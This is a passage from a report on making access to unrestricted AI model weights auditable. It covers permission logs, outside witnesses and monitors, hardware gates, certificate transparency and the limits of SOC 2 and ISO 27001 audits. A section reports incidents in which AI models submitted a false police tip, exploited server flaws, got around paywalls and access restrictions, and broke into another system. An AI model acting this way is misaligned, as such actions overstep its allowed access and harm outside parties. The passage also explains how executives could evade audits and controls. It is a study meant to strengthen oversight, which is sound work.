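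Over the following days, Berulis noticed missing records and changes to access rules that had no documented approval. The agency's cloud bill had risen by 8% in a month, with no new resources to account for it. As a rough second record, the bill suggested activity that the agency's own records didn't show, but it couldn't identify who was responsible. Berulis also acknowledged that the agency had too many generic administrator accounts whose use nobody reviewed, so other explanations are possible.

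The agency denied the allegation. A spokesman said that it had not given DOGE access, that DOGE had not asked for any, and that an internal investigation had found no breach (MPR News, *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data*, 2025). A White House spokeswoman said DOGE had been "extremely public and transparent" in its work across government, including at the Board (Michigan Public, 2025).

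A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, published *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026). The report covers 16 April to 25 July 2025, when two DOGE staff were formally assigned to the agency. GAO found no sign-ins to their accounts. It did not examine March, and so did not test the allegation, because the agency's inspector general was already investigating it. That investigation was still open in July 2026, according to a Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026).

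GAO did find gaps in the later records. The agency had deleted the two employees' accounts on individual systems in August 2025, so GAO could not verify how much access they had been given. For three other systems, the DOGE staff had made their requests orally, and agency staff had no document specifying the level of access. Wired concluded that the deletions had destroyed the record of what DOGE staff opened and when. That goes further than GAO's findings, because GAO could still read the sign-in logs of the main accounts. But with a permanent log entry showing the old and new settings, GAO could have verified the access levels long after the accounts were deleted.

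Outside auditors had similar trouble elsewhere in the government. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published in September, concluded that Congress and the public lacked assurance that several agencies had protected their systems and data. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that GAO could not determine the full extent of DOGE's access at the six agencies it reviewed, and that two of those agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate.

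If the order at the Labor Relations Board was real and staff obeyed it, the agency's account records for early March might look the same as if nobody had created any accounts. The agency and Berulis would then be describing the two versions of the week in Yue Zhao and colleagues' proof. Microsoft hosted the agency's cloud systems, so any administrator records it still holds might show whether the agency or Berulis is right.

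### Access that works only after the change is logged

The designs so far either depend on staff using the approved route or detect a change after it has taken effect. A stronger design makes access depend on the log entry, so an unlogged change has no effect. Web browsers already apply this idea when they reject website certificates that lack proof of logging. Apple took the idea further with Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop.

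Apple promises that nobody except the user can read these requests, not even its own staff. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the log helps enforce that promise.

1. Apple publishes a measurement, which is essentially a hash, of all the software that runs on the servers. It puts the measurement in a public append-only log.
2. Each server provides cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. This is hardware attestation, and it relies on a security chip that the server's ordinary software can't alter.
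3. The user's device compares the attested measurement with the log.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. Otherwise, it sends them nothing.

Suppose an Apple executive ordered engineers to install server software that secretly copied requests. Users' devices would refuse to send requests to servers running that software until Apple had added it to the public log.

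Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it. Researchers can inspect each release and check the log's consistency with tools described in MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Given the delay, Apple could run a deceptive release for weeks before any outsider examined it, but could not later remove it from the log undetected.

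Apple left out the emergency route. It argues that limits on administrators are exceptionally difficult to enforce once they are using highly privileged access during an outage. Its servers therefore have no debugging tools and no remote shell, which would let an administrator type commands into a running machine. Only log data of types specified in advance can leave a server.

The system depends on genuine hardware, so Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it. Several Apple teams check the server again at the data centre while an observer from outside the company watches. The server gets the certificate that users' devices require only after these checks. Apple (2026) has also published a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examined Apple's claims about its controls over server setup for the year to April 2026.

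### What an equivalent for model weights would need

An AI company could encrypt its weights and keep the key in tamper-resistant hardware, which would act as a gate. The gate would release the key to a server only after checking four things:

- The log contains an entry that names this user and this model, and the entry has not expired.
- An outsider already holds a checkpoint that covers the entry.
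- The user has proved their identity, so that an entry for one person can't admit another.
- The server attests that it is running logged software, which will serve only that user and won't copy the weights elsewhere.

On Friday night, the administrator could change any setting and the model would remain encrypted. The chief executive could still get access, because nobody has a veto, but only after the grant was recorded as entry six in the log and a checkpoint of the log was sent outside the company.

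The user's device is the hardest part of Apple's design to reproduce. Apple also writes the device's software and could in theory send out an update that skips the check, but customers own the devices and researchers can examine them. Nobody outside an AI company is in a comparable position with its weights. If the company alone controls the gate, the chief executive can order it replaced with one that skips the check.

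The company could make that harder by logging the gate's own software and designing the gate to withhold the key from any unlogged replacement. It could also split the key, so that opening the weights takes one share from the company and another from an outside organisation. A thief who stole only the outside share couldn't open the weights. But work on the model would stop if the outside organisation's systems failed, so the company would probably want a spare share, and whoever controlled the spare could bypass the gate.

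A user's device also has the request first and can withhold it from a suspicious server, whereas an AI company creates the weights on its own machines. Restricting access to the finished model doesn't protect the weights if someone has already saved an unencrypted copy. The training machines would therefore have to be inside the protected area too, but banning remote shells and debugging tools there would seriously burden researchers, who change and inspect their software all the time.

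A single failure would also do more harm. Apple assumes a very skilled attacker with physical access might defeat some of a server's protections. It limits the damage by encrypting each request for only a subset of servers and by hiding users' identities from the system that assigns requests to servers, so one compromised server can read only a small portion of requests. Weights can't be spread out in the same way, because every group of servers that runs the model needs a complete copy.

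Two practical problems are easier to solve. First, an inclusion proof shows that a grant is in the log, but not whether the company has since withdrawn it, so permissions should expire quickly or the gate should check a list of current permissions. Second, nobody can get new access if the log fails. The company could run spare copies of the log, and it should let staff shut a model down without going through the gate.

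Finished models that staff use through an interface are the natural place to begin, because running them is a fairly narrow task, like running Apple's service, and because they are what the chief executive in the example wants. Some of the components exist. By October 2026 Anthropic had a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and it was signing all the text that passed between models and other software inside the company. It had also tried doing some of its work in isolated environments, mainly to learn how much they would slow its staff. None of this requires a log entry before someone gets access. But if the signed records also identified users, an auditor could compare the records with the permission log and look for anyone who had used the unrestricted model without a grant.

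Records of use would also help if the chief executive asked an engineer who already has access to run the model for him. No control on permissions can catch this, because there would be no permission change to log. The record of use would show only the engineer's name, though.

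## Outside witnesses and monitors: evidence from web certificate logs

A hardware gate that waits until an outsider holds a checkpoint protects little if that checkpoint comes from a different log than the one the company uses. The company signs every checkpoint, so it can sign one set for its own staff and systems and another for its auditor.

### Two histories of the same Friday

Suppose the hypothetical company keeps two versions of its permission log that share entries one to five. Entry six is the example grant in the version that staff and the gate see, but a renewal of an engineer's access in the auditor's version. Both versions then grow normally. Even if the auditor asks for a consistency proof every night, each one will succeed, because it compares the auditor's version only with earlier states of itself. An administrator who asks for proof that the grant is in the log will also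 get a valid one.

Security researchers call this a split view. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, a formal analysis of the logs that record website certificates, Treitz (2026) points out that a split view comes to light only if different parties compare what they have seen. If the auditor and the administrator both hold checkpoints for six entries, they will find two different roots, both signed by the company. If their checkpoints cover different numbers of entries, they can demand a consistency proof between the two, which the company can't produce. The company can't merge the versions later either. To avoid detection, it would have to keep the auditor and the administrator from comparing checkpoints for as long as both kept their old ones.

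The exchange of checkpoints, which engineers call gossip, can prove that a log has two histories but not what the difference was meant to hide. Treitz found that gossip between browsers and monitors would correctly identify a dishonest log, but would not show whether the organisation that issued a certificate had also cheated. That limit matters less at an AI company that runs its own log, because the log's owner is also the suspect.

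Gossip also works only if someone starts it. An administrator who sends a checkpoint to the auditor is in effect accusing their employer of fraud, and few people will do that on suspicion alone.

### How many witnesses must be honest

Witnesses routinely make this comparison. A witness is an outside party that keeps the company's latest checkpoint and countersigns each new one only after a consistency proof shows that it extends the last one the witness signed. Unlike a timestamping authority, a witness that has signed a checkpoint containing one version of entry six will refuse to sign a checkpoint containing the other.

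The auditor, the staff and the gate then agree to accept a checkpoint only if at least *k* of *n* named witnesses have signed it. To pass off two conflicting checkpoints, the company needs *k* signatures on each, or 2*k* in all. An honest witness will provide at most one of these, and a dishonest witness can provide two. If *d* witnesses are dishonest, the company can succeed only when:

```
2k ≤ (n − d) + 2d,   which means   d ≥ 2k − n
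```

It follows that at least 2(*n* − *k*) + 1 witnesses must be honest to rule out a split view. A smaller number, *n* − *k* + 1, ensures that every accepted checkpoint carries at least one honest signature. The company might then show different versions to different honest witnesses, but they would discover the split as soon as they compared what they had signed. With five witnesses, the numbers are:

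| Signatures required | Honest witnesses needed to prevent a split | Honest witnesses needed to expose one later | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against dishonesty, but one crashed server would stop the company from granting any new access. Requiring four of the five looks like a reasonable compromise, particularly if the witnesses also publish what they sign.

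Everyone who relies on the witnesses must know their names and public keys in advance. Otherwise the company could invent a few witnesses, or start a second log under a new key. Browser makers address the same problem by keeping lists of the certificate logs they trust and those logs' public keys.

A witness needs little computing power and sees no entries, so a university or even a rival AI company could do the job. But a witness checks only that the log is consistent, and a log containing the example grant would pass. Someone still has to read the entries to find the grant in entry six.

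### What monitors do

A monitor reads a log's entries and looks for ones that should not be there. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) distinguishes monitoring from consistency checking by the evidence each produces. A consistency check can produce indisputable cryptographic proof of misconduct, such as the deletion of an entry. A monitor finds suspicious entries, which are not conclusive proof. The chief executive can explain a suspicious entry by saying that he needed the unrestricted model to prepare for a board meeting, but he can't explain away two conflicting checkpoints.

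Monitoring is also more work. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) explains that a monitor must run continuously and inspect every entry in its copies of the logs. Many website owners therefore rely on a monitoring service and have to trust it to report what it finds. Dahlberg and Pulls designed an extension that would let customers verify the service's notifications.

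A monitor can also find a bad entry and do nothing. Treitz calls this sleeping on it, and notes that others can't distinguish a monitor that ignored a certificate from one that never received it. Signed receipts would show which had happened, though Treitz presents them as a demonstration, not a finished proposal. An AI company's monitor could similarly sign a weekly statement that it had read the log up to a certain entry. If the example grant were discovered two years later, the board would know whether the monitor had seen it.

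### Why browsers require logging

Certificate Transparency is the largest working test of these ideas. A website's certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Browsers trust hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, to sign these statements, and any of them can generally sign one for any site. Someone with a false certificate for a bank can impersonate the bank to anyone whose traffic they can intercept.

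In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Most browsers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency systems. The break-in prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts. Its designers accepted that they could not prevent every false certificate and aimed to make all certificates visible instead. The procedure has four steps:

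1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to public append-only logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority usually puts these promises into the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it comes with promises from at least two logs.

In the fourth step, browsers made logging compulsory, though no law required it. In 2017, *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* described this as a step major browsers would eventually take. Treitz found that by 2026 the rule was in force in Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave.

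Browsers check that a log has promised to record a certificate, but not that the log's operator kept the promise. Asking the log would reveal which site the user was visiting, so no major browser checks every certificate this way. A dishonest authority working with two dishonest logs could therefore issue a certificate that browsers accept and monitors never see. Browsers trust only seven or eight logs, and an attacker can choose which two to use. Treitz concludes that all but one of the logs must be honest, which matches the *n* − *k* + 1 rule for witnesses.

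Google partly closes this gap with random checks. Chrome users who opt in send Google a sample of the promises they receive, and Google checks whether the certificates are in the logs. Treitz proved that this removes the need to trust the logs for any certificate that Google audits, provided that Google is honest and knows which certificates are genuine. If each use of a false certificate has a probability *p* of being checked, the chance of catching at least one of *n* uses is:

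```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With a 1% sample, an attack on 100 users has a 63% chance of being detected, and an attack on 500 has a 99% chance. Random checks would be much less effective at an AI company, because the example grant happens only once. An auditor who sampled 1% of the signed receipts for permission changes would have a 1% chance of picking the one for that grant. But even at 1,000 changes a day, the company's software could easily send the auditor every receipt.

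### Symantec and Entrust

Certificate Transparency includes no penalties, but browser makers can refuse to trust a certificate authority. Treitz cites Symantec, once a major authority, as a successful case. People found several improper certificates in the logs and traced them to the company, and browser makers then stopped trusting its certificates.

Chrome and Mozilla later announced that they would not trust certificates Entrust issued after November 2024. Cloudflare attributes the decision to concerns about Entrust's compliance with security standards. The cut-off applied only to new certificates, so websites had time to find another supplier. Entrust arranged with a competitor, SSL.com, to keep providing its customers with certificates that browsers would accept.

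Browser makers could act against both companies because a certificate is nearly useless if browsers reject it and other certificate authorities could serve the same customers. Few outsiders have comparable power over an AI company, though some regulators might.

### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that converts website names into numerical addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had issued them for internal testing and had entered the addresses incorrectly.

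All 12 certificates were in public logs. Fina revoked five of them within 33 minutes, but the other seven stayed valid for between nine days and more than three months. The first public question about them appeared on Hacker News, an online forum, on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. Two people then reported the problem to Cloudflare through its channel for security flaws, but staff misclassified both reports. Cloudflare's security team noticed the problem on 3 September, when it saw a message on a public mailing list. Three of the certificates were still valid that day, according to another public notice, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025).

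Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice sooner. It operates certificate logs, and it sells a monitoring service that warns customers about improper certificates. It gave three reasons for missing these:

- Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- It had so many names and certificates that staff could not review them all by hand, and it had not built adequate filters.
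- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

Cloudflare also described the detection as lucky. Most programs that use a service like 1.1.1.1 don't require proof of logging, so Fina could have issued working certificates without putting them in any log. Chrome, Apple, Mozilla and Android did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, though it couldn't rule out misuse. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare had no way to verify this.

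Once people were looking, the logs helped them find the certificates quickly. Cloudflare had a list of nine certificates within 15 minutes of declaring an incident, and it later found the other three. Microsoft began blocking the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare notified it, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

Organisations other than Cloudflare also have gaps in their monitoring. *SoK* reports that monitors cannot guarantee that they retrieve a complete set of certificates, so a fraudulent one may be in a log unnoticed. Some misses are likely because authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day. Fina's certificates are a more worrying case for anyone designing a permission log, because Cloudflare's monitoring would have missed them even with complete data.

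### How an AI company differs

An AI company's log would be much easier to read in full than the web's certificate logs, because it would have far fewer entries. If the company made a thousand permission changes a day, one person with decent software could look at all of them. But there could still be too many alerts. If the software flagged 2% of changes, the monitor would receive about 7,300 alerts a year, and the example grant would be one of them. A rule that flagged only changes involving unrestricted models and senior executives might produce a few alerts a month, and somebody would probably read those.

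Judging the entries would be harder. Cloudflare could recognise Fina's certificates as improper because it knew it had not asked for them, and any domain owner can apply the same test. An outsider who reads that two aides have gained access to an unrestricted model for "executive review" doesn't know whether they need it. The staff who run the model may know, but they work for the chief executive.

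Fixed rules can replace some of this missing knowledge. A program could flag the example grant because it lacks an approval and an expiry date and conflicts with the policy then in force. A more careful chief executive would amend the policy first, have a loyal subordinate approve the request and set the access to expire in a year. The grant would then satisfy every rule, and the monitor would have to decide whether the amended policy was reasonable, which takes judgement and some knowledge of how the company works.

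Browsers also reject an unlogged certificate immediately, on millions of devices that the certificate authority doesn't control. An AI company would need something like the hardware gate to get the same effect.

The most important difference between certificate logs and a permission log may be that certificate logs are public. Cloudflare had the strongest interest in finding Fina's certificates but missed them, and strangers found them instead. A permission log would be confidential, so if the appointed monitor missed an entry, no stranger could catch it. A company could reduce this risk by appointing several monitors, or by publishing entries with the names hidden so that a journalist could at least ask who had received access on a Friday night.

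### Unnoticed activity at Anthropic

Events at Anthropic in 2026 suggest that an AI company can hold a record of something for months before anyone acts on it. The events involved model behaviour, and there is no sign that an executive was hiding anything, so they are better evidence about whether a company pays attention to its records than about whether it is honest.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore,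 2026) reports that the police complained that nobody had informed them for months.

When the police looked, they found their own copy of the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Each organisation therefore had a record that the other could have used as a check, but the police did not know there was anything to look for. Their spam filter kept a worthless tip from detectives, as intended, but it also hid a real incident.

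Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact.

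Anthropic found these problems in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to a Ukrainian article whose title means *Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents* (Syzov, 2026). Syzov takes this as a sign that the company knew too little about what its software was doing at the time. That seems a fair reading, although for some of the 81 days Anthropic may have known about the false tip but not yet told the police.

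In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. After similar incidents came to light, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of such tests and found three break-ins, but not this one. SecurityWeek reported that the scan had left out a separate batch of transcripts. Anthropic came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR, which was investigating the incidents, and then found the January break-in in a new scan.

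An outside investigator's request seems to have led Anthropic to the missing transcripts by accident. A permission log with checkpoints would make such a gap easier to spot, because a monitor who had received 140,000 entries from a log of 150,000 would know at once that 10,000 were missing.

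## What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits test

AI companies already pay outsiders to examine who can reach their systems, mainly because corporate customers want assurance before they hand over data. Customers usually ask for one of two documents. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion, made under American professional standards, on a service company's controls. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company manages information security as an international standard requires. OpenAI and Anthropic have both.

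In either audit, the examiner mostly tests whether a company follows controls it chose for itself. A change that loosens access rules can pass if it went through the proper channel, even when the person who benefits controls that channel. The chief executive in the example grant skipped the channel on Friday night and amended the policy afterwards. An auditor could catch him only if the audit covers the right system and the auditor examines the right change.

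### How a SOC 2 engagement works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria that SOC 2 auditors apply. Its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) covers the five subjects in its title. A company decides which of them to include, but the security criteria always apply. A 2022 revision changed the accompanying advice but not the criteria, as Colby (2023) explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*.

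An engagement has four main steps:

1. Management describes the system, including its boundaries, the company's commitments to customers and the controls meant to meet them.
2. Management signs a statement that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable.
3. The auditor tests the controls by questioning staff, inspecting documents and settings, and examining records of particular events.
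4. The auditor gives an opinion and lists any audit exceptions, which are cases where a control did not operate as the company had described it.

The company being audited decides what the audit will cover before the auditor starts work. KPMG, a large accounting firm, advises companies to begin by listing the systems they want evaluated and to base the criteria on their commitments to clients.

*System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), which METR commissioned, covers METR's live platform for testing AI models but excludes developers' sandboxes and other accounts outside production. An AI company could similarly exclude its research clusters. METR's auditor also did not examine Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. Instead, METR reviews Amazon's own SOC 2 report once a year. An auditor who took this approach at an AI company would have little reason to ask the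 cloud provider for its record of permission changes, which might be the best check on the company's own log.

METR's report is a Type 1 report, so the auditor gave an opinion only on whether the controls were well designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and describes each test and its result. One example, QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026), covers the year to the end of February 2026. QuesTek, which sells software for designing new materials, has taken the unusual step of making the whole report public.

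A Type 1 examination dated after the policy amendment would miss the example grant, but a Type 2 examination of the whole year would include the week when the settings did not match the policy.

### The criteria on access, change and oversight

The security criteria have numbers that start with CC, for "common criteria". CC6 covers access, CC8 covers changes to systems, and CC1 covers oversight by managers and the board.

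| Criterion | What the company must do | One company's control |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.2 | Authorise users before giving them access, and remove access when the authorisation ends | METR reviews access every quarter |
| CC6.3 | Base access on roles or responsibilities, and consider least privilege and segregation of duties | QuesTek assigns access by role, including for its most powerful administrators |
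| CC8.1 | Authorise, document, test and approve changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures | At QuesTek, somebody other than the author reviews each change to application code |
| CC1.2 | Have a board that is independent of management and oversees internal controls | METR's senior managers brief the board on security risk at least once a year |

Least privilege means giving people only the access their work requires. Segregation of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone.

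These criteria leave companies a lot of latitude. METR plans to review its access lists four times a year and QuesTek reviews its lists once a year, yet both reviews count towards the same criteria. The AICPA adds more specific "points of focus", but these are advice, and an auditor need not assess each one. Under one, the owner of an information asset authorises access to it, and under another, the company watches for unauthorised actions by authorised staff. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes a further point from the 2022 revision, that nobody should approve or test their own change.

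A company that followed all the guidance in SOC 2 and ISO 27001 would still have to decide who owns the unrestricted model. If the owner is the chief executive or a subordinate he appointed, the owner's permission may count as the required authorisation.

The oversight criterion, CC1.2, is no more demanding. An AI company could probably meet much of it with a yearly briefing like METR's, and it doesn't require managers to tell the board about individual permission changes. The example grant could be eleven months old before the board next discussed security, and the briefing might not mention it.

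Many of the criteria also end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 engagement, these objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and the requirements for how its system should work. Customers of an AI company care mostly about their own data. If the company has never promised them anything about which employees can use an unrestricted model, an auditor could reasonably treat the example grant as irrelevant to the objectives. The company could make such a promise in a contract or a public statement to customers, which would give the auditor a commitment to test.

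### How auditors report failures

QuesTek's auditor concluded that the company's controls had operated effectively "in all material respects". The same report lists several exceptions:

- Two of the four former employees in the auditor's sample had kept their access for more than one business day after leaving.
- The company missed its own deadline for fixing 917 of 932 high-severity security flaws and 45 of 46 critical ones.
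- One of six high-risk systems did not enforce the company's password rules.

The auditor could give a favourable opinion despite those numbers because the opinion covers the whole set of controls and provides only "reasonable assurance". Auditors use their judgement to decide how many failures would change an opinion. If 98% of repairs can miss a deadline without changing it, a single grant of access without approval is unlikely to change it either.

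The exceptions also give counts without names. The example grant might appear as a statement that the company had no record of approval for one of 25 access requests. A customer reading that would not learn that the request came from the chief executive or that it was for an unrestricted model.

Management can then add its own explanation. QuesTek attributed the leavers' access to a gap between two IT employees, and the late repairs to a contractor that had since closed. Both explanations may well be true, but the auditor did not test them and expressed no opinion on them. In the same part of the report, an AI company could describe the missing approval as a clerical oversight.

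Exceptions are so common that one more would hardly attract attention. KPMG's *SOC Reporting Benchmarking* (2024) analysed more than 400 reports that the firm's British branch issued between 2021 and 2023. Only 2% of the Type 2 reports had no exceptions, compared with 41% of the Type 1 reports. About 20% of all reports carried a qualified opinion, meaning the auditor found failures serious enough to affect whether the company met a criterion or objective. Most of the reports were for financial companies, and many followed standards other than SOC 2, so the rates for AI companies could be quite different.

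In KPMG's data, access controls made up 8% of all controls but produced 17% of the exceptions. Qualified opinions typically involved problems with access or system changes. Controls that split duties between people made up only 3% of all controls. KPMG considers them important for preventing fraud and would expect at least 10%.

### Which facts about the example grant would count

Suppose the unrestricted model is within the audit's scope and the auditor picks Friday's grant for testing. The result depends on which controls the company has described:

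| Fact about the grant | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nobody independent approved it | Exception, if the company requires approval for each grant |
| The policy in force on Friday did not allow it | Exception, if the auditor compares the grant with that version of the policy |
| It has no expiry date | Exception only if the company requires time limits |
| The chief executive requested access for himself | No exception, unless a control restricts such requests |
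| The stated reason was "executive review" | No exception, if the company only requires a reason |
| Staff later reviewed the access list and kept all three names | No exception, because the review took place |
| The company amended the policy a week later | No exception, if the right person approved the amendment |

The first two facts are the best evidence against the chief executive, and both depend on accurate dates. An auditor who saw only the current policy and an undated list of users would miss the second fact and perhaps the first.

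Friday's grant is an example of management override, in which executives use their authority to set aside controls that bind everyone else. QuesTek's auditor warned, in what appears to be standard wording, that people can circumvent any system of controls.

A more careful chief executive could avoid an override by amending the policy first and having a subordinate approve the request. The auditor would find an authorised policy, an approved request and a matching setting, and record no exceptions, even though the three people would have the same access as before.

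### What a sample of 25 can find

Auditors often test a control on a sample of the events it applied to. Suppose the hypothetical company made 400 permission changes during the audit period and the auditor picks 25 at random. If the example grant is the only improper change, the auditor has a 6.25% chance of picking it.

If five of the 400 changes were improper, the auditor would miss all of them only if all five were among the 375 left out of the sample. The chance of picking at least one is therefore:

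```
1 − (375/400 × 374/399 × 373/398 × 372/397 × 371/396) ≈ 0.28
```

The auditor would find at least one of the five about 28% of the time. If the company's software recorded the example grant as three changes, one for each person, the auditor would have about an 18% chance of picking at least one of those changes.

A sample this small is much better at detecting widespread carelessness than a single improper change. If 40 of the 400 changes lacked approval, the auditor would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one. To have a 95% chance of finding a single improper change, the auditor would need to examine 380 of the 400. The odds also worsen as the company grows. At 1,000 permission changes a day, a sample of 25 from a full year would include any particular change about once in 14,600 audits.

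Auditors can select changes by type instead of at random. An auditor who examined every change involving an unrestricted model or a senior executive would be certain to see the example grant, as long as the company had recorded it accurately.

Auditors also test every item in a population, usually when there are few items or when software can compare them all. QuesTek's auditor read every security incident ticket from the year but only a sample of the tickets for code changes. For administrators' access, the auditor inspected user lists, which show everyone who has access when the list is produced. If software enforces a rule, an auditor may test the rule itself instead of hundreds of events, and then check who can change it.

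A permission log suits complete testing because a program can check all 400 entries against fixed rules. The terms of the engagement are more likely to prevent such testing than the cost of computing.

Neither method works if the list is incomplete. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to get a complete inventory of models before sampling, and to compare it with records from training jobs and deployment systems. The same precaution makes sense for permission changes. KPMG reports that some exceptions arise because a company can't provide evidence that its list is complete and accurate.

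An auditor could use checkpoints from outside witnesses to confirm that the company had handed over every entry in its log, but not that the company had logged every change.

### How ISO 27001 certification works

ISO 27001 is a standard for a management system, meaning the way a company identifies security risks, assigns responsibility for them and corrects failures. The company defines the scope, which can be the whole organisation or a few products. It assesses the risks within that scope, decides which controls it needs, and then compares its choices with the 93 controls in Annex A of the 2022 edition.

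The company records the result in a statement of applicability, where it lists the controls it considers necessary, explains why it included them and states whether they are in place. It may leave out a control from Annex A if it justifies the omission.

Four of the Annex A controls bear directly on the example grant:

- **Access rights (5.18):** the company grants, reviews, changes and removes access according to its own access rules.
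- **Privileged access (8.2):** the company restricts and manages powerful permissions, such as those of administrators.
- **Logging (8.15):** the company produces, stores, protects and analyses logs of relevant events.
- **Change management (8.32):** changes to information systems follow a set procedure.

ISO 27002, which gives advice on each control in ISO 27001, recommends that people with privileged access be unable to delete logs of their own activities. It also suggests protecting logs with hashing and append-only files. A company that built a log outsiders could check would therefore be following existing advice, but it can get an ISO 27001 certificate without building one.

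An accredited certification body examines the company in two stages. Its auditors first review the documents and the company's readiness, then interview staff and inspect records to see whether practice matches the documents. They record failures as nonconformities, and the company must correct any major ones before it can be certified. Certificates normally last three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers part of the system, and do a fuller audit before renewal.

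If the auditors found the example grant, they could record a nonconformity against the access rights control, because the grant broke the company's rules for a week. But auditors also rely on samples during these visits, and one who checked only current access would miss the grant.

The standard also requires top management to establish the security policy and review how well the system works. This is sensible in most companies, because security suffers when executives ignore it. But if the chief executive is the threat, the same person helps set the rules and judge the results.

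A certificate also contains less information than a Type 2 report. It identifies the scope and the statement of applicability, but it doesn't list the auditors' tests or the nonconformities they found.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists SOC 2 Type 2 reports for two consecutive periods, January to June 2025 and July 2025 to June 2026. Both reports cover security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. The periods have no gap between them, so an executive could not have timed a change to fall between them. The second period ended just before OpenAI began suspending and restoring internal access to its models in July 2026, so any audit of those changes would fall in the next period.

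The 2025 report covered OpenAI's interface for software developers and three versions of ChatGPT for organisations: Enterprise, Edu and Team. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists eight business products. Six of them, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer platform and the coding assistant Codex, are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, a related privacy standard.

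Anyone can view OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate, which covers the developer interface, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The SOC 2 report is available only to customers and other users with an account on the portal. Salesforce also distributes the 2025 report to its own users. The terms attached to that copy of OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report* let people read it only to evaluate OpenAI's services for their company, and forbid them to show it to outsiders without OpenAI's consent. If a law compels them to disclose it, they must notify OpenAI if legally allowed, and help if it wants to object.

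Those terms would prevent a customer who noticed a worrying exception from telling a journalist or a safety researcher. SOC 2 reports are commonly confidential, and they often contain a clause restricting their use to customers, regulators and a few other groups. METR's and QuesTek's reports contain that clause, but both organisations published them. A company that prefers to keep the details private can commission a SOC 3 report, which contains the auditor's opinion but doesn't describe the tests and results.

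Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its developer interface. It offers copies of the documents on request through its portal. The public list doesn't give the period of the SOC 2 reports or the boundaries of the systems they cover.

ISO 42001 is a newer standard for managing AI. A certified company must have a policy on AI, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and keep improving how it manages them. As with ISO 27001, the company defines the scope and justifies its choice of controls, so a certificate alone wouldn't show who can use an unrestricted model. OpenAI's list of product certifications does not include ISO 42001.

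### Whether the audits cover weights and research clusters

OpenAI and Anthropic do not state on their public compliance pages whether these audits cover the storage of model weights or the computer clusters they use for research. The system descriptions in the full SOC 2 reports may include this information, but people who read those reports generally can't publish it.

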